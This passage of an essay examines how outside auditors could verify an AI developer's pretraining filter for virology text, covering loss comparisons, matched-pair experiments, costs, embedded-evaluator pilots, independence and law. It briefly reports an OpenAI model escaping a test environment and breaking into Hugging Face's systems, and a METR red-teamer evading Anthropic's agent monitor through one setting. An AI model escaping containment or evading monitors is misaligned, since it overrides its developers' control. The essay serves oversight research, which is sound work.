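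Apollo also suggests starting with old training runs or with the data between two nearby checkpoints. For a pretraining filter, an old run would let auditors practise without exposing the current recipe. Data from a short stretch wouldn't show that the rest was clean, just as 300,000 clean documents don't. Apollo says it intends to carry out these assessments and points out that they needn't delay a release, because auditors can work while training continues.

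### Making developers' loss figures comparable

Auditors can also use checkpoints to measure a model's loss on text of their choice. Developers began publishing some of their own loss figures in late 2026, for a different purpose. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's results for models going back to GPT-3.5. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response on December 4.

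Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models for the evaluation organisation METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Outsiders can't recalculate the figures because they have neither that code nor the models from before post-training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that the acceleration is a measurement error but notes that the test set was small.

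It is also impossible to tell from the two curves whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models predict text better. Each company used its own data and units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The comparison is difficult partly because each company has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token.

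Suppose, for example, that one model splits a passage into 130 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another splits it into 180 tokens with an average loss of 0.65. The second model looks 28% better. But multiplying average loss by the number of tokens gives a total loss of 117 for both, so both models assign the same probability to the whole passage. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens makes the comparison fair.

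The models also have to be tested on the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could create a shared dataset fairly easily. To check claims about filtering, the third party would need two sets of private passages, one on dangerous virology and one on ordinary biology. Each developer would let an auditor measure loss on both sets, using the model from before post-training. A model trained on filtered data should do unusually badly on the virology relative to the biology. Regulators could then compare companies' models on the same scale, which they can't do when each company chooses its own benchmark.

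Developers could game such a test. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z. They worry about a company that wants to look less capable than it is, and Larch would have the same motive on the virology passages. Suppose Larch trains its model to give a virus's name a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Each appearance of the name then adds about 46 to the total loss, so five appearances in a 1,000-token passage raise the average by 0.23, even if the model knows everything else about the virus. An auditor who looked at the loss token by token would notice this trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would also need to read the training code and data, and try retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities.

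Even an honest result would have more than one explanation. If Larch's model does worse on virology than a competitor's, the filter might be responsible, or the competitor might have bought more medical journals for training data.

### Reading the logs of a matched pair

The auditor can test the filter's effect without any new training if Larch has already trained a matched pair of models and kept the records. The two configuration files should be identical except for the list of training documents. The auditor can then compare the models' loss curves, which should stay close on ordinary text and gradually separate on virology. If the curves also separate on ordinary text soon after one run crashed and restarted, something other than the filter may have changed.

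The auditor can re-run a few segments of each model's training to confirm that Larch trained both as described, then test the saved models on private questions. A complete log of Larch's other jobs would show whether it trained more pairs without reporting them. This evidence can support a causal claim about the two models in the pair. If they have 6 billion parameters and Larch sells a model with 100 billion, the auditor still has to decide how far the result applies to the larger model.

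Without a matched pair, the auditor can confirm every detail of Larch's one run but can't tell from the records how well the filter worked. The run's logs would look the same whether the filter had removed most of the model's dangerous knowledge or hardly any.

The auditor could ask Larch for an experiment much smaller than training a second full model. Larch would train one copy of its last pretraining checkpoint on all the documents that the filter removed, about 200 billion tokens, and another copy on the same amount of text from the filtered corpus. Comparing the two copies would show how much virology the removed documents can still teach the model. The table compares the cost with the rest of the audit.

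| Step | Computing cost for Larch's model | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the whole corpus | $78,000 | 0.3% |
| Recheck flagged documents with a larger model | $8,000 | 0.03% |
| Test memorisation at the checkpoints | $300,000 | 1.3% |
| Re-run 300 of 10,000 segments | $700,000 | 3% |
| Train two copies of the last checkpoint | $470,000 | 2% |
| Train a second full model | $23.5 million | 100% |

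The auditor could settle most of Larch's process claim and roughly quantify its content claim for less than 5% of the cost of training. In checking the process claim, the main thing the auditor could miss is a small amount of secret text in a few segments. With the checkpoints, the auditor could also test the outcome claim before and after post-training. Testing the causal claim would require the two extra training runs, which add another 2% of the training cost.

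Those runs would be an imperfect substitute for training without the filter from the start. Text that comes last in training has an unusually strong effect, so the experiment might exaggerate what the filter achieved. But in the 800-million-parameter models that Roland and colleagues trained, teaching a subject only at the end worked about as well as teaching it throughout. If the copy trained on the removed documents learned almost no extra virology, that would be fairly strong evidence that the filter made little difference. An outside group couldn't run this experiment on its own model, because only Larch has the checkpoint and the removed documents.

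## Do auditors get the access and independence they would need?

An auditor can check much of Larch's virus filter, but needs material that only Larch can provide, such as the removed documents and the checkpoints. Larch can refuse to provide it, or can agree and then keep an embarrassing result out of the published report. By December 2026, the heads of several AI companies had promised or endorsed unusually deep access for outside evaluators, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations. The announced scopes centre on alignment, post-training and monitoring, with no mention of a pretraining filter.

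### From testing models to working inside companies

Outside evaluators have usually received a model shortly before its release and tested it by asking it questions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that auditors should also have the weights, so that they could fine-tune the model and study its internal workings. It argued that they should see how the developer built the model too, including the code, documentation and data, which would include the records of a pretraining filter.

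*Frontier AI Auditing* later proposed graded levels of assurance. Auditors examine a system for a limited time at the lowest level and check continuously at the highest, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. An auditor would need something close to the highest level to confirm that Larch had not filtered one corpus and trained on another.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds reasons for embedding evaluators in companies, which have grown stronger as companies use their own models more. A model can do serious harm inside a company long before its release, so evaluators who wait for the release may test it too late. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs.

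These arguments led to embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so the monitor was much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day.

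A batch of journals that skips Larch's filter would be a similar fault. Nobody would find it by questioning the model, and the company could describe the filter sincerely and still be wrong.

The second assessment followed an incident in which OpenAI's internal models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries but couldn't query the model involved. The AI agents they used for the analysis were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run.

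In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators on an ongoing basis, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk teams. On September 12, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". The heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support.

Six days after Altman's promise, AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories on what would make such arrangements credible. It asks for evaluators that no AI company owns or governs and that keep full editorial control. They shouldn't have other significant business with the company or accept payment that depends on their findings. The letter also asks companies to embed several organisations, let them say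 publicly where they disagree, and be open about the access those organisations receive. It covers companies' training practices as well as their models, so a pretraining filter would fall within its scope.

A few days later, OpenAI published its own list of four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles, which included time for the company to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Apollo Research welcomed the companies' commitments but warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access and resources, or companies ignored their findings.

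### What OpenAI's pilots cover

On November 16, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research group, and Goodfire is a company that studies how models work internally. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes most of the terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of its own pilot.

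| Evaluator | Subject | What OpenAI promised |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a later test of its monitors | Checkpoints, the model's attempts at training and test tasks, monitoring records |
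| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's post-training alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | The models' internal workings |

Six people from Apollo were to spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's pilot runs for six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027.

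Apollo's assignment comes closest to covering pretraining. METR's first assessment covers reinforcement learning, and Transluce's covers tests that follow pretraining. One of the four claims Apollo set out to test was that training had not encouraged models to subvert their developers. Tice and colleagues found that stories about AI in the pretraining text can change how a model answers questions about such behaviour, so an evaluator could reasonably ask to see that text. But even if Apollo's scope were read generously, it wouldn't include a filter for text about biological weapons.

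That choice of subjects makes sense because models had broken out of test environments that summer, and checking whether a company can detect this is more urgent than checking whether it left some virology text in its training data. But these pilots don't show that outsiders have checked OpenAI's data filtering.

The access also falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

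OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These are fair points about a pilot. But an auditor of Larch's filter would still want to talk to the engineer who loaded the journals, and Larch might not think to put that engineer on the list.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

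In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said the company was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence its decision while talks continued.

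Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, writing that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced in November, which was already less than Altman had promised. The memo called the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Apollo had earlier said the pilot's terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

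The two sides may be describing the same offer. Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI meant to start small and add more, while Meinke was objecting to what his team could see at the time. OpenAI had promised "selected" checkpoints and "relevant" training data, and the dispute is partly about who decides what those words mean. The talks were continuing as of December 5.

A filter audit would not work if the auditor were restricted to one part of training. Re-running 300 of the 10,000 segments in Larch's run is a useful test only if the auditor picks them at random. If Larch picks them, it can leave out every segment it altered. The auditor could then correctly report that all 300 segments matched, but readers would learn almost nothing about the other 9,700.

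### Would employee-like access reach the filter?

Even a company that kept its promise in full might not show evaluators its pretraining data. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, but these staff may never have seen the raw corpus. At Larch, the engineers who prepare the training data would have the relevant records, and an evaluator with a risk assessor's permissions might not be able to open them.

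Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the monitoring of internal AI agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and alignment. They list the integrity of training data in an appendix of further uses. They write that checking it would require working closely with the whole team that makes the models more capable, which goes beyond what they recommend. An evaluator would need to access the training pipelines and observe the people who run them.

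A short visit is also likely to come at the wrong time. To measure how much Larch's filter misses, the auditor needs to plant test documents before the filter runs. Larch filters its corpus before training begins, so a team that arrives for the training is too late, even if it stays for the whole run. A four-month visit would be long enough to watch a run like Beam's, which took Reflection about 22 days. A continuous presence would solve the timing problem, and Charnock and colleagues recommend one because companies' systems change so quickly.

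Auditors also need access to computing. The audit of Larch's filter described earlier would cost about $1.6 million in processor time, not counting a second full model. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI pays for the computing and decides on requests for further access. An auditor with similar terms at Larch could get every file it asked for but still lack the processors to re-run any training.

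Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This reveals very little of OpenAI's confidential information, and it lets readers see whether the auditor found no problems or was unable to look for them.

### Who decides what the public reads?

Publication terms can vary widely between engagements. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and non-public information. METR prepared a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies could not veto the public report, but Charnock and colleagues note that METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement's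 scope and terms.

The November pilots have somewhat better terms. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to discuss the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement, and Apollo soon discussed those limits publicly.

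Transluce also has editorial control of its report and a similar right to say that redactions mattered. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some.

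Apollo's agreement also lets it publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a Larch engineer tells an auditor that 3 million journal articles never went through the filter. Under the same terms, the auditor could publish this only if Larch formally confirmed it or the auditor found the fault in the logs. If Larch wouldn't confirm it and the logs were outside the agreed scope, the auditor could say only that Larch had declined to confirm something, and how this limited the auditor's conclusions.

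METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 is the best test so far of what an auditor can accomplish under such limits. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving, and concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research, and said that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated it. NPR reported that the assessment had raised concern about how close companies were to having AI build more powerful AI by itself.

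METR, an auditor with inside access, publicly contradicted Anthropic on an important question, and Anthropic allowed it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers can see METR's conclusion but can't check most of the reasoning, so they have to rely on METR's reputation.

An audit of a pretraining filter could easily end the same way. Amodei's proposal would let a company redact commercially sensitive information but not findings that merely look bad. A filter's threshold and the proportions of Larch's data mixture are commercially sensitive. Readers would most want to know what share of dangerous documents the filter misses, but Larch could argue that this number is commercially sensitive too.

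Some audit agreements might let a company withdraw before anything is published. Suppose ten developers invite auditors to examine their filters, and four of the filters turn out to be faulty. If those four developers withdraw, the public sees only six favourable reports. Charnock and colleagues discuss a version in which the company must still disclose that the audit took place, so readers would at least know that four reports were missing. They would prefer that companies could not block publication at all. They also note that companies may invite auditors mainly when they expect favourable results, which no rule about publication would correct.

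### The companies' reasons

Companies have good reasons to be careful, and several apply especially strongly to pretraining data. Larch's filter has gathered 190,000 virus manuals in one place, which may well be the most dangerous collection Larch owns. An auditor has to work with these manuals to check the filter, but Larch would be irresponsible to send out copies.

A detailed public report could also help attackers. If it revealed that the filter was weak on scanned books in one language, anyone who wanted to plant dangerous text in Larch's next corpus would know where to put it. For an open-weight model, attackers could use the report to learn which knowledge the model probably still had.

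Trade secrets are harder to protect from evaluators who work in a developer's offices. Competitors would like to know, for example, what data Larch trains on and in what proportions. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators may overhear conversations or learn from employees how a company approaches a problem. They suggest confidentiality agreements among other safeguards, but evaluators would still remember any useful ideas they picked up.

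A court could also order a developer to hand over an auditor's records. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, an American bank, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Publishers that think Larch copied their books would want to see an auditor's inventory of its corpus. Because an audit creates this record, a developer that volunteers for one takes a legal risk that its competitors can avoid by refusing.

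Other industries have dealt with similar problems. In patent cases, each side's experts inspect the other's source code on a secured computer, with every visit logged and no copies leaving the room. Some senior bank examiners can't accept paid work from a bank for a year after supervising it. Larch could apply both rules to an auditor and keep the manuals on its own machines. Its concerns justify strict conditions on how an auditor works, but they are a much weaker reason for keeping the filter out of the audit, since a company can protect a corpus in a locked room about as well as it can protect its model's weights.

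### Can evaluators afford to be harsh?

An auditor who needs a company's permission may want to be invited back. Joe Bak-Coleman argues in two blog posts that this dependence and other ties make the leading evaluators much less independent than they look. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members get money from the same circle of donors and share staff and advisers. For example, one of METR's board members was a founding adviser to Transluce.

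The forum has a written standard for independence, AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page dates to December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the forum. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that the standard's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that the standard can't address evaluators' hope of future access. He imagines an evaluator whose sister runs the company under test and offers the evaluator a generous job partway through the evaluation.

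Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work may be excellent, but readers would be right to treat it as help with safety rather than an audit.

Bak-Coleman shows that evaluators have motives to go easy on developers, but he gives less reason to think that they have done so. METR said publicly that Anthropic's risk report understated something important, and Apollo criticised OpenAI within three weeks of announcing their pilot, though both evaluators have more to lose from angering a developer than almost anyone. But these are only the cases we know about, and an evaluator who softened a report would leave no public trace.

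There are several ways to protect auditors' independence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI had to approve the staff Transluce sent. Charnock and colleagues also suggest rotating evaluators, as nuclear regulators do with resident inspectors, to keep them from becoming too friendly with the people they inspect. They think banning everyone with past ties to AI companies would be impractical because so few people have the necessary skills.

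That shortage is probably worse for pretraining audits. Auditors can better judge whether a developer filtered its data properly if they have prepared a corpus of trillions of tokens themselves, and most people with that experience work for a developer or recently did.

### What the law requires

No law described here expressly requires a developer to let an outsider check a pretraining filter. Illinois's SB 315 comes closest. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. They must also hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with that section of the law. The audits start in 2028, and Illinois is the first state to require them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

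In such an audit, the auditor could reasonably ask for proof that Larch ran its filter if Larch's framework lists the filter as a protection against catastrophic misuse. But the auditor may have no reason to look if Larch mentions the filter only in the report that accompanies a model. A cautious lawyer at Larch might therefore advise leaving the filter out of the framework. Even a thorough compliance audit would probably verify only that Larch ran the filter, because Larch can keep a promise to run a filter whether or not the filter works.

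California's SB 53 has required developers to publish frameworks and report incidents since January 2026. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties to publish frameworks and report incidents from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law requires an annual independent audit. Both could make it riskier for a developer to make a false public statement about a filter, but someone would first have to discover that the statement was false.

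In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. These evaluations help verify outcome claims. The AI Act separately requires a summary of the training data, but outsiders cannot compare the summary with the corpus. The EU may go further on access. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission's AI Office invited experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations.

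The White House Accord, under which AI companies made commitments to the US government, might also give auditors access. OpenAI says its November pilots fulfil its commitments, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. If OpenAI is right, a company can satisfy the accord without letting anyone examine its pretraining data, because the pilots don't cover that data.

According to Faisal, OpenAI has argued against publicly led oversight on the grounds that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. That may be true today, but expertise doesn't give an evaluator the right of entry. Apollo has the expertise, and it still had to argue with OpenAI about what it could see. A law could let private specialists do the work without letting the company set the scope. American nuclear plants have at least two resident inspectors each, who don't need an invitation from the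 operator.

### Outside training as a check on auditors

People who can train their own models don't need a developer's permission to publish. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, reported that their false documents about weapons had backfired, and no company could have redacted the result. This independence gives them an advantage over auditors, but it helps with only some of the claims an auditor might get wrong.

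Training models outside Larch doesn't help if the auditor misreports what Larch did, because a university's models will look exactly the same whether the auditor reports the unfiltered journals, overlooks them, or finds them and keeps quiet. A second auditor would be a far better check, especially one that Larch didn't choose, and so would an employee with legal protection for reporting the fault.

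It can expose an implausible claim about a filter's effect. In the earlier invented example, a university found that a virus filter lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's test score by 13.6 points. If an auditor reported that Larch's filter lowered a similar model's score by 25 points, noise between runs couldn't explain a difference that large. Larch might have a better classifier, or the auditor might have accepted a pair of models that Larch had arranged to look good. The university couldn't tell which, but it could ask a precise question in public, and the auditor would have to answer it or explain why Larch wouldn't allow an answer.

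If the auditor reports 16 points instead, the university has little basis for disputing the figure, because a different corpus could easily account for a difference of 2.4 points. Outside training can therefore expose only large exaggerations. It might still discourage some small ones, since an auditor who knows others can run similar experiments has more reason to be careful.

Training models also teaches people what to ask for. The *Deep Ignorance* co-author who questioned Anthropic about its replacement text did so because his own team had seen how much the choice mattered. An auditor who has only read about filtering might accept "we replaced the removed documents" without asking what replaced them. Evaluation organisations could get this experience from training runs that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, much less than testing a frontier model's filter would cost.

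Outside groups can also depend on developers. A university that relies on a developer's computing credits has the same reason to soften its criticism as an evaluator who wants to be invited back. Groups that use public supercomputers instead avoid this problem.

Independent training works best as a check when it comes before the audit. The university can publish the gap it predicts for a 32-billion-parameter pair, and an auditor inside Larch can then report the measured gap. Larch could still redact its threshold, its data mixture and the names of its sources, but it would have trouble arguing that a single difference between two test scores is a trade secret. Readers could then compare the measured gap with a prediction made by people who didn't need Larch's permission.
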